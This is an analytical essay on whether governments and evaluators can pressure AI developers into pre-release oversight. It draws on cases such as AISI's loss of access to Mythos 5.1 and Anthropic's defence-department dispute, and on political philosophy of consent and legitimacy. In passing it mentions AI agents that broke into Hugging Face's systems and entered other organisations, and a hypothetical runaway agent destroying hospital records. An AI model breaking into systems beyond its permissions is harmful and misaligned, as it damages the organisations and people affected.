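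So DeepSeek had no fixed objection to foreign regulators. The demands it accepted were specific and easy to meet. The Garante's questions about data stored in China may have been harder to answer, because Chinese law can oblige companies to assist the state.

### Clearview AI and fines that nobody can collect

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search tool to police forces. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed penalties on it totalling about €96 million. France imposed €5.2 million of this because Clearview had ignored an earlier order. The company replied that it had no offices or customers in the EU and was not subject to EU privacy law. When the Dutch regulator fined Clearview in 2024, the company's chief legal officer called the decision unenforceable.

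Events have largely proved him right. European regulators could find no local assets to seize, and in October 2025 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria because fines had not stopped the company. In Britain, a tribunal agreed with Clearview in 2023 that the regulator lacked jurisdiction and overturned a £7.5 million fine. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back, so the fine could still be upheld, but the decision did not require Clearview to pay it.

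American plaintiffs achieved more. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under Illinois's biometric data law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States. In 2025 a court approved another settlement that gave the people in Clearview's photographs a 23% stake in the company. American courts had power over Clearview's assets and customers, so it had to negotiate.

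Compliance would also have been expensive, because European regulators wanted Clearview to delete Europeans' faces, and its collection of faces is its product. Leaving a country was cheaper and changed little for the people whose faces it had collected. For example, Clearview stopped serving Canadian customers in 2020, during an investigation there, but refused to delete Canadians' photographs. An AI developer could likewise decline to offer a model in a country whose computer networks the model could still attack.

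### Products withheld from the EU

Technology companies often warn that European rules will cost Europeans new products. Some products did arrive late.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | 18 months |
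| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image-reading models | September 2024 | The licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Not released there |

Regulation clearly caused some of these delays. Google postponed Bard after Ireland's privacy regulator complained that it had received too little information, and Meta paused its assistant when the same regulator objected to training on Europeans' posts. Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for its delay. Anthropic gave no such explanation for Claude, and companies often release products in stages for other reasons, such as translation or a shortage of computing power.

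Most of the products eventually arrived, so the table is better evidence that rules delay companies than that they drive them out. Meta's exclusion is the main exception. Meta repeated the restriction for Llama 4 in April 2025. Because anyone could download the models elsewhere, the licence did more to deter European businesses than to keep the technology out of Europe.

These disputes were about privacy and competition. None of the companies was refusing a safety test, so the delays are weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a demand for access under the AI Act.

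### Britain's AI Security Institute and Mythos 5.1

Britain has relied on developers' goodwill. When an MP asked in October 2025 about making pre-release tests compulsory, AI minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

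For a while, AISI's inability to punish developers seemed to make it easier to get access to their models. In June 2026 the government told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The European Commission had spent months talking to Anthropic about Mythos without reaching a similar arrangement. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

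Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 with relaxed safeguards on 1 September 2026, but only to approved partners, and AISI did not receive it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. It also cited a Financial Times report that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier.

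AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Anthropic said in its announcement, as relayed by the Greek news site enikos.gr, that it was working with the US government to extend access to other domestic and international partners as soon as possible.

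#### The reported White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

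That official and Politico's other source were anonymous, as The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* points out. Anthropic declined to comment on the report. Some later accounts were more definite than the evidence allowed. For instance, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* described a block on all testing bodies outside the United States.

| Claim | Basis | How firm it is |
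|---|---|---|
| AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 | Its director's letter | Confirmed |
| No organisation outside the US had the model at release | Anthropic, as de Zoete reported | Confirmed by the company's own announcement |
| The White House asked two companies to hold back new models | Two unnamed people | Reported, and plausible |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Inference from the reports | Unproven |
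| The US later dropped the request | A report in the Telegraph | Reported; consistent with British ministers' statements |
| AISI was testing the latest models by 12 October | Narayan's speech | Confirmed, though he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon |

Anthropic may have had its own reasons for keeping the new version of Mythos in the US. The US government had restricted the previous version in June, so a cautious company might have done this without a further request. The official's account also doesn't explain why AISI was able to test Astra before its release. American reviewers may have finished with Astra first, or the policy may have been newer or looser than the official claimed.

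#### How access returned

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's claim that the institute would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, in The Business Times, reports that spokespeople for Trump and two companies did not immediately reply to Reuters.

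Narayan announced the next day that Britain had worked with the US government and the developers to "retain access". Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan credited a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and company leaders together. According to The Indian Express, ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

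Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the first report, and Narayan did not say whether AISI had since received that model. The evidence about OpenAI is clearer, because AISI's December results came from a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI (TRT Haber).

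British lobbying may have worked, but there are other explanations. If the policy was only that the United States should test each model first, the delay would have ended anyway once the American tests were finished. The administration was also becoming somewhat less hostile to oversight. Two days before the Telegraph's report, the administration's AI task force had told developers to report security incidents.

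Nobody in this case threatened Anthropic on Britain's behalf. The institute had no penalty it could impose, and ministers negotiated mainly with Washington. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome was.

### When a home government causes or protects a refusal

Some companies refuse oversight because their home government has told them not to cooperate with foreigners. China gave its auditors this instruction, and the White House reportedly gave it to OpenAI and Anthropic. In such cases, foreign pressure on the company alone is unlikely to work, because the company risks worse trouble at home if it gives in. The American law on delisting Chinese companies worked because the companies' losses also mattered to the Chinese government, which could change the rule.

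The United States could make its request persuasive without a new law. An executive order in early June 2026 had already set up a voluntary arrangement for the US government to preview powerful models before any other partner. RUSI objects that the threshold for which models are covered is classified, so outsiders cannot check how officials apply it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the export controls that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later in June lasted less than three weeks. After that, a company would have good reason to take a White House request seriously even if it was free to decline.

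RUSI argues that a shared international standard for access would help developers resist such pressure. Each company now negotiates alone with its government. A company that had signed the same terms as its rivals could at least point to an obligation to everyone else.

A home government can protect a company's own decision to refuse oversight by threatening anyone who tries to change it. In February 2025, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign digital taxes and regulations that he considered unfair to American companies. Such threats can work. In June, he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days.

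The EU has been harder to pressure. It fined Musk's social network X €120 million in December 2025, and later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the country. The Commission still sent its formal questions to American AI developers in 2026. But it could have softened its demands or delayed a case to avoid a trade dispute, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from ordinary slowness. A developer that expects such protection will think a penalty less likely, so the same fine will influence its decision less.

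### Laws that reach beyond the border

Britain's Parliament could make model access a legal duty instead of relying on developers' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a new regulator that could require independent checks and delay or prohibit a model's deployment. The regulator would be separate from AISI, which might let the institute stay on friendlier terms with developers.

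Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the government had already proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If that description is right, the clause goes well beyond the plans in Narayan's speech. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, had complained that those plans placed "no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

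Britain can pass a law that covers a company in San Francisco more easily than it can enforce one. The committee itself acknowledges that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies beyond Britain's jurisdiction. If the White House told Anthropic to withhold a model and British law required the company to hand it over, Anthropic could obey both only by staying out of Britain. But the legal duty might help Anthropic argue in Washington for sharing the model, because the company would otherwise lose British sales.

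The EU has a similar difficulty with models that developers keep out of Europe. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, discusses whether the AI Act would cover a model that was blocked in the EU but used to hack systems there. The Act covers some AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but it is unclear whether an attack from abroad would count as such use. Anthropic could also argue that the Act doesn't apply because the model was still in research or testing.

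### Weights that nobody can recall

Pressure on a developer is much less effective after the developer publishes a model's weights. Italy's order against DeepSeek affected the company's chatbot, but Italians could still download the weights of its R1 model and run them without DeepSeek's help.

Even the United States has found open models hard to keep out. American civilian agencies are not allowed to use DeepSeek, yet two Republican committee chairmen reported in November 2026 that Chinese models had become widespread in the American economy. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they found that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support and that Anysphere built its main coding model on one from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. The chairmen want stricter limits on Chinese models, so they have an interest in making the models' spread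 sound alarming, but the companies themselves confirmed these uses.

A government can still pressure the businesses that use or host an open model. That may keep the model out of a power station, for example, but it gives the original developer only a weak reason to let evaluators see its training data or its next model.

Restrictions on closed models may leave other governments with even less influence over how American developers behave. RUSI warns that countries which fear losing access to American models will turn to open ones, and notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Those governments could at least examine the open models' weights themselves.

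### Acting together

A country that threatens to exclude a developer cannot take away more than the profit the developer makes there. Suppose giving evaluators access costs a developer $300 million a year, and the developer makes annual profits of $80 million in Britain, $150 million in the EU and $100 million in Japan. If only one of them demanded access, the developer would leave that market rather than pay. If all three did, leaving would cost it $330 million a year, so it would do better to accept.

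The three governments would have to share one evaluation. If each required its own, at a cost of $300 million per evaluation, the developer would owe $900 million and would leave all three. So to coordinate, governments must agree on tests and trust each other's results, as well as threaten the same penalty.

They have some foundations to build on. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with organisations like AISI, and several already use AISI's free testing software. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek common safety standards in 2027. But the United States belongs to the G20, and Trump wants developers largely to police themselves. An agreement without the United States would not cover developers' largest market, and the White House could threaten each participating country separately if it objected.

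### When pressure has worked

| Refusal | What the refuser stood to lose | What it would have had to give up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese audits, 2020–22 | American share listings | Control over audit records | Full inspections |
| OpenAI in Italy, 2023 | A market it wanted to expand in | Some control over users' data | Changes within a month |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | New users | Some data practices | Changes within about ten weeks |
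| DeepSeek and Italy's privacy authority, 2025 | A small, unpaid market | Possibly answers about data in China | App left the stores |
| Clearview in Europe, since 2022 | Little that regulators could seize | Part of its main product | No known change |

Pressure succeeded when the company, or the government behind it, could keep something it valued by meeting a clear demand. The size of the penalty mattered less than whether anyone could collect it. Clearview's European fines far exceeded the cost of OpenAI's new privacy notices, yet only OpenAI changed.

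These cases give only limited support to the hope that pressure can get a frontier model opened to inspection. OpenAI and DeepSeek changed how they treated their users but did not let evaluators inspect their models. Only the Chinese audit firms accepted a thorough inspection that their government had earlier opposed, and the American regulator had asked for over a decade before Congress set a deadline. But the sample leaves out companies that gave in quietly at the first hint of a penalty, so pressure may work more often than the public cases suggest.

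The evidence suggests that the European Commission is the outsider most likely to succeed in pressuring American frontier developers, because it controls a large market and can describe in law exactly what it wants. Its pressure is most vulnerable to opposition from the US government. A developer may still grant access that US officials merely dislike in order to keep its European sales, but if they forbid the access, the Commission would have to bargain with the White House, as Britain did.

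## Whose consent makes oversight legitimate?

If the European Commission obtained a frontier model by threatening fines, that would not show it had a right to the model. A developer may argue that nobody has the right to examine its property without its consent. Supporters of compulsory oversight answer that other people's consent matters too, or that authority doesn't depend on consent at all. Political philosophers have long debated whose consent, if anyone's, authority requires. They have mostly considered individuals and states, and their theories have different implications for a company that refuses oversight.

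### Consent and fair play

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without consenting. Because few people expressly agree to be governed, Locke held that anyone who uses a country's territory, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly consents to obey its laws while there. On that view, OpenAI consented to European law when it began selling ChatGPT in Europe.

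A. John Simmons objected in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that using a road does not mean agreeing to anything. Real consent is deliberate, and the person must have a reasonable chance to decline. People usually get no chance to refuse the laws of the country they are born in, and they usually can't afford to move to another. The objection is much weaker when a company enters a foreign market, because its lawyers can read the rules first and it can stay out, as Meta did when it withheld some Llama models from Europe. The objection still mostly holds in a company's home country, since few American developers could realistically leave the United States.

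Consent is only part of Locke's theory. He also thought that even without a government, anyone may restrain a person who attacks others, whether or not the attacker agrees. A developer's refusal therefore defeats claims that depend on its agreement, such as METR's claim to see a model under a contract, but not claims to protect people from harm. Locke leaves room for argument about whether a risk of harm is enough to justify restraint.

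H. L. A. Hart proposed another source of obligation in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). When people restrict their own freedom under common rules, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. Suppose several developers submit to outside tests, and customers come to trust AI products as a result. A developer that profits from that trust while refusing to be tested is taking advantage of the others.

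Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people can't create a duty by handing out benefits nobody requested. If neighbours take turns entertaining the street over a loudspeaker, a resident who enjoyed listening doesn't owe them a day at the microphone. Meta could likewise say that it never asked other companies to sign the Code of Practice. Fair play also gives the victims of an accident little basis for complaint. Developers that accepted testing could resent one that didn't, but a hospital hit by a cyberattack was never part of their arrangement.

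### Service and arbitrary power

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. A developer already has a reason not to release a model that would help criminals attack hospitals. If its managers are rushing to beat a rival, following an outside tester's instructions on when to wait may lead them to the right decision more often than their own judgement would. If so, their refusal would not make the tester's authority less legitimate, because they would still have the same reason to follow the tester.

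This kind of authority varies with the subject. Britain's AI Security Institute might judge a model's hacking ability better than its developer does, but know less about how to train it. The institute would then have authority over security tests but not over training methods. Critics of regulation can also use the theory, because it implies that an agency that understands less than the developer has no authority.

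Stephen Darwall has objected that knowing better does not give anyone a right to command. An accountant who could manage a neighbour's money better than the neighbour has no right to take over the account. Likewise, an evaluator's skill is a good reason for a developer to take its advice, but it doesn't entitle the evaluator to the developer's model.

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as not living under someone else's arbitrary power. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. For Pettit, power stops being arbitrary when it has to follow the interests and opinions of the people it affects. The public has no such control over a developer that decides alone whether to run a dangerous model, however careful the developer is. Refusing oversight preserves the developer's arbitrary power, so the refusal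 can hardly count as a reason to let the developer keep it.

Pettit's test applies to overseers as well. An inspector who could close a laboratory for any reason would have arbitrary power over its owners and staff. Some of Pettit's critics think the likelihood of interference matters, not whether someone has the power to interfere. They would worry less about a developer with a long record of care, but outsiders can rely on that record only if somebody has checked it.

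### The argument from risk to others

The strengths of these theories can be combined in an argument that doesn't require anyone to accept the whole of Locke or Pettit.

1. Competent adults can accept a serious risk to themselves, and their consent normally permits others to expose them to it.
2. Nobody can accept a serious risk on behalf of strangers who have given them no authority to do so.
3. Developing some frontier models may impose serious risks on people outside the company.
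4. Most of those people have neither consented nor authorised the developer to consent for them.
5. The developer's own willingness to run the risk therefore does not permit it to impose the risk on them.
6. When someone may be imposing a serious risk on strangers without their consent, that person's objection is not enough to rule out outside checks.
7. So a developer's refusal cannot by itself settle whether outsiders may oversee it.

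The attacks on Hugging Face and on the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered support the third premise, although the harm fell far short of the catastrophes that supporters of oversight fear most. A defender of developers should challenge the sixth premise. The argument for that premise is an analogy with breath tests, which would not protect anyone from drunk drivers if drivers could avoid them by objecting.

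This conclusion does not establish who may inspect a developer or how deeply, and it does not imply that the developer has done anything wrong. The developer's objection may still count, for instance if it shows that a proposed test would expose secrets for little benefit.

#### Every activity imposes some risk

Nozick saw that if people needed permission from everyone they might harm, nobody could drive. To avoid this result, Sven Ove Hansson proposed in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly qualifies, because most people whom cars endanger also benefit from them, and drivers endanger one another to a similar degree.

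A nurse whose hospital loses its records to a runaway AI agent does not endanger OpenAI in return, though she may gain from AI in other ways, such as better diagnoses. But driving is a poor precedent for a developer that refuses all oversight, because drivers need licences and insurance, and those rules are part of the reason other people can reasonably accept the danger of driving.

#### The size of the risk is disputed

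A critic can accept the argument but deny that frontier models are dangerous enough for it to apply. This dispute may be a reason to inspect before restricting. Suppose that an accident would cost $50 billion. Officials think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous and a 90% chance that it is nearly harmless. A dangerous model would have a 1% chance of causing the accident, and a nearly harmless one would have a 1 in 100,000 chance. A $100 million safeguard would remove the danger, and a $5 million inspection would reveal which kind of model it is.

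| Policy | Inspection | Expected cost of safeguard | Expected accident losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | None | $50.45 million | $50.45 million |
| Require the safeguard without inspecting | None | $100 million | None | $100 million |
| Inspect, and require the safeguard only if the model is dangerous | $5 million | $10 million | $0.45 million | $15.45 million |

With these invented figures, someone who thinks the model is probably harmless should oppose an immediate order to install the safeguard but support an inspection. Inspecting would cost more than doing nothing if the model had less than a 1.25% chance of being dangerous. It would also waste money if the inspectors could not tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

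Somebody still has to choose the 10%. Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that when people need a common decision but disagree in good faith, a majority vote treats them as equals. The developer knows the model best, so its estimate deserves attention, but it also has the most to gain from a low number.

#### A power to inspect is dangerous too

Inspectors could leak a model's weights, and a government could use inspections to punish its critics. A leak would endanger the strangers the inspection was supposed to protect, who have not consented to that risk either. The argument from consent therefore applies to inspectors as well as developers. An agency's confidence in its own security does not show that it is good enough, so someone else has to be able to check. These risks are a strong objection to inspectors who answer to nobody, but a weak one to supervised inspection.

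### Leaving the decision with the developer

A government may have good practical reasons to leave a developer alone, such as its officials' ignorance and the danger of regulatory capture. If it does, the developer's decision stands and strangers live with the results. The state also helps enforce that decision. For example, police would remove an uninvited inspector from a laboratory, and a court could penalise an engineer who gave the developer's trade secrets to a rival. Robert Hale similarly argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that employers' bargaining power depended on the state's enforcement of property rights.

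Defenders of non-intervention can reply that using force is worse than failing to protect someone, so anyone who wants to use force must justify it first. That presumption is reasonable when a company endangers only people who have agreed to the risk, but it is weaker when the company endangers strangers. Even Nozick, who wanted a minimal state, thought people could prohibit some risky conduct if they compensated the people the ban disadvantaged. On his view, a government might owe something to a developer whose model turned out to be harmless, perhaps the cost of the inspection.

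Leaving the developer alone therefore requires a positive reason to trust its decision, and a government's failure to act is not such a reason. A good safety record that outsiders had verified would be one, and so would enough insurance to compensate victims.

### What gives an outsider standing

Even if a developer's refusal isn't decisive, that doesn't entitle everyone to inspect the company. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from reflecting people's wishes, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems effectively. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process in between, including its openness and accountability.

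| Outsider | Input: whose wishes it represents | Output: what it can achieve | Throughput: how it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | Voters in its own country | Can compel, but often lacks technical staff | Courts and opponents can challenge it; may act for partisan reasons |
| Expert agency | The same voters, through the law that created it | Good results if it has enough staff and access | Depends on duties to explain decisions and accept appeals |
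| Private auditor | Nobody, unless a law gives it a role | Can check claims but not enforce changes | Depends on who chooses, pays and rechecks it |
| Company-funded evaluator | Nobody outside the company | Can learn a great deal but not compel | Weak if the company controls the scope and the report |
| Campaign group | Its members and donors | Can publicise problems, usually without inside access | Varies; few formal duties to the companies it criticises |

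Schmidt thought that good procedures cannot make up for a lack of representation or results, but that bad ones can undermine both. A scrupulous private evaluator therefore deserves to be believed, but that does not give it the right to give orders.

An auditor's authority has to come from someone else. A contract gives it only the developer's permission, which the developer may later withdraw. A law can give it some of the legislature's authority, as Illinois has done and California's proposals for private assessors would partly do. The law also has to secure the auditor's resources. In the twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, data and model access they needed were at most partly independent.

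Campaign groups don't need anyone's authority to criticise a company, because everybody has freedom of speech. They need a stronger justification once officials act on their judgements. For example, the Future of Life Institute can keep its reviewers' individual grades confidential when it publishes its index. But if a government used the index to award contracts, a company that lost one would be entitled to know how the reviewers had reached its grade. Victims have a stronger claim to answers than campaigners do. Hugging Face could demand an explanation from OpenAI, regardless of its own expertise, because OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems.

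### Conditions for legitimate pressure

An outsider with good standing can still abuse it. The theories and objections above suggest six conditions for a public body that wants to compel a developer or penalise it for refusing:

- A published law should authorise the demand, so that a developer can find out in advance what officials may require.
- The demand and any penalty should be proportionate to the danger, with milder measures first unless there is an emergency.
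- Officials should give reasons connected to that danger, and not to the developer's politics or its criticism of them.
- The developer should be able to appeal to someone independent, before the penalty takes effect if time allows.
- Anyone who sees secret material should have to protect it, because a leak could harm the public as well as the company.
- Others should be able to investigate, correct and replace the overseer.

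The European Commission's formal requests to developers have a fairly strong claim to legitimacy on paper, because they state their legal basis and purpose, and a developer can challenge a fine in court. The White House's reported request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from Britain has a weak claim, because nobody published a legal basis for it or offered a way to appeal.

### The defence department and Anthropic

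The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is a harder case. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms of use for the department's version forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

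The government wanted Anthropic to lift restrictions on its customer, which is different from asking to examine the company's safety. Anthropic was not refusing to be tested. The department and cloud companies evaluated each Claude model before officials used it, and Anthropic could not see their prompts or shut the model down afterwards.

#### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise national security systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

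Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company under two statutes. The next morning one of his under secretaries emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

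#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California over one designation and the wider bans, and in Washington over the other. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in the California case on 27 August. She gave three separate grounds, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026): the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and gone beyond the statute. She rejected a further claim about the separation of powers.

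The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in the California case concerned sabotage by an "adversary", while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that FASCSA did not require the department to show malice. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought it did, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

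The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, and the difference between the statutes doesn't explain that disagreement. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them. The D.C. Circuit found that they acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

Lin's injunction still blocks the California designation and the wider bans, but the department can exclude Anthropic from its contracts under FASCSA. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and it was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because the court had reversed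 rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not many to predict from.

#### How the pressure measures up

| Condition | What the government did | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Relied on two statutes; announced a wider ban on dealings with contractors | One designation upheld so far; the other and the wider ban struck down |
| Proportionality | Barred contractors from any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military | The wider ban was excessive; exclusion from defence contracts is more defensible |
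| Reasons | Wrote a four-page memorandum after two of its three main actions | Weak, and it later abandoned the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models |
| Appeal | Allowed 30 days to appeal, after the designation had taken effect | Independent courts heard the case, but only afterwards |
| Confidentiality | Did not seek Anthropic's secrets | Not tested |
| Accountability | Acted under an elected president, notified Congress and faced judicial review | Largely met |

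The best argument for the department is about accountability. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes the institute's brief to the D.C. Circuit, the only one an outside group filed in support of the government. The institute argued that officials answerable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier able to withhold or limit critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and a soldier can't wait while a company decides whether an operation fits its terms of use.

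That argument justifies buying from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and Lin's order does not require the government to use Anthropic, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* points out. The argument seems a much weaker reason to make a contractor stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military. The alleged danger is also less convincing because the government continued to talk with Anthropic about its Mythos model, though the D.C. Circuit majority regarded that cooperation as limited.

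The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Both incidents appear less serious in the California record. According to that record, the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An unnamed executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Anthropic's chief executive later told the department that the company had no objection.

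The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department had skipped a procedure the law required before a designation, but called the error harmless. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, reports that the judges cited the urgency of the war with Iran, which began within days, and noted that Anthropic eventually responded without changing Hegseth's mind. A court may reasonably decline to cancel a decision over a missed step, but the step mattered more for legitimacy, because officials who have already announced a final decision are unlikely to listen to the other side with an open mind.

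The argument from risk to others doesn't simply favour either side. Anthropic meant its restrictions to protect people from unreliable weapons and from mass surveillance, including surveillance that existing law might allow. Those people had not consented to such risks, but they had not chosen Anthropic to protect them either. Congress could decide by statute which surveillance and autonomous weapons to allow, and it has a better claim to do so than the company or the department.

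The dispute may also make safety oversight harder. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics company that refused to send unprotected staff into a war zone would also be a supply chain risk. A developer that expects officials to punish refusals has good reason to be wary when they ask to test its models, even if the tests are sensible.

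### People who have no vote

A cyberattack by an American company's model could shut down a clinic in Nairobi. The patients could not vote for the Congress that might have regulated the company or for the president who might have overruled its testers. American oversight could protect them, which would give it some output legitimacy in Kenya (legitimacy based on results), but Kenyans would have no say in it.

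One answer is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin concluded that this principle would give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything, because almost any decision could affect almost anyone. No government will hold a worldwide vote on a model release, but it could give foreigners something less than a vote, such as a warning about dangers that affect them or a right to complain to its regulator.

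Foreign governments can also represent their own people. Kenya has as good a claim as the European Union to set rules for models sold within its borders, though it has far less leverage. Neither can claim a general right to govern an American laboratory, because the laboratory's staff and neighbours cannot vote in EU or Kenyan elections. Their claims are strongest over products sold in their own markets and dangers to their own residents. The White House reportedly asked for new models to be kept from Britain, which shows how officials who answer only to American voters can leave another country less able to judge the dangers it faces.

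International testing could give these publics some influence, but formal participation may not give them much. Adan and colleagues borrow the phrase "paradox of participation" for arrangements that formally include poorer countries while others set the priorities and allocate the money. Kenya's part in the safety institutes' joint exercises fits that description, since in all three the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya's institute would have more authority if it could choose which dangers to test for, run the tests on computers it controlled and publish the results without another member's approval.
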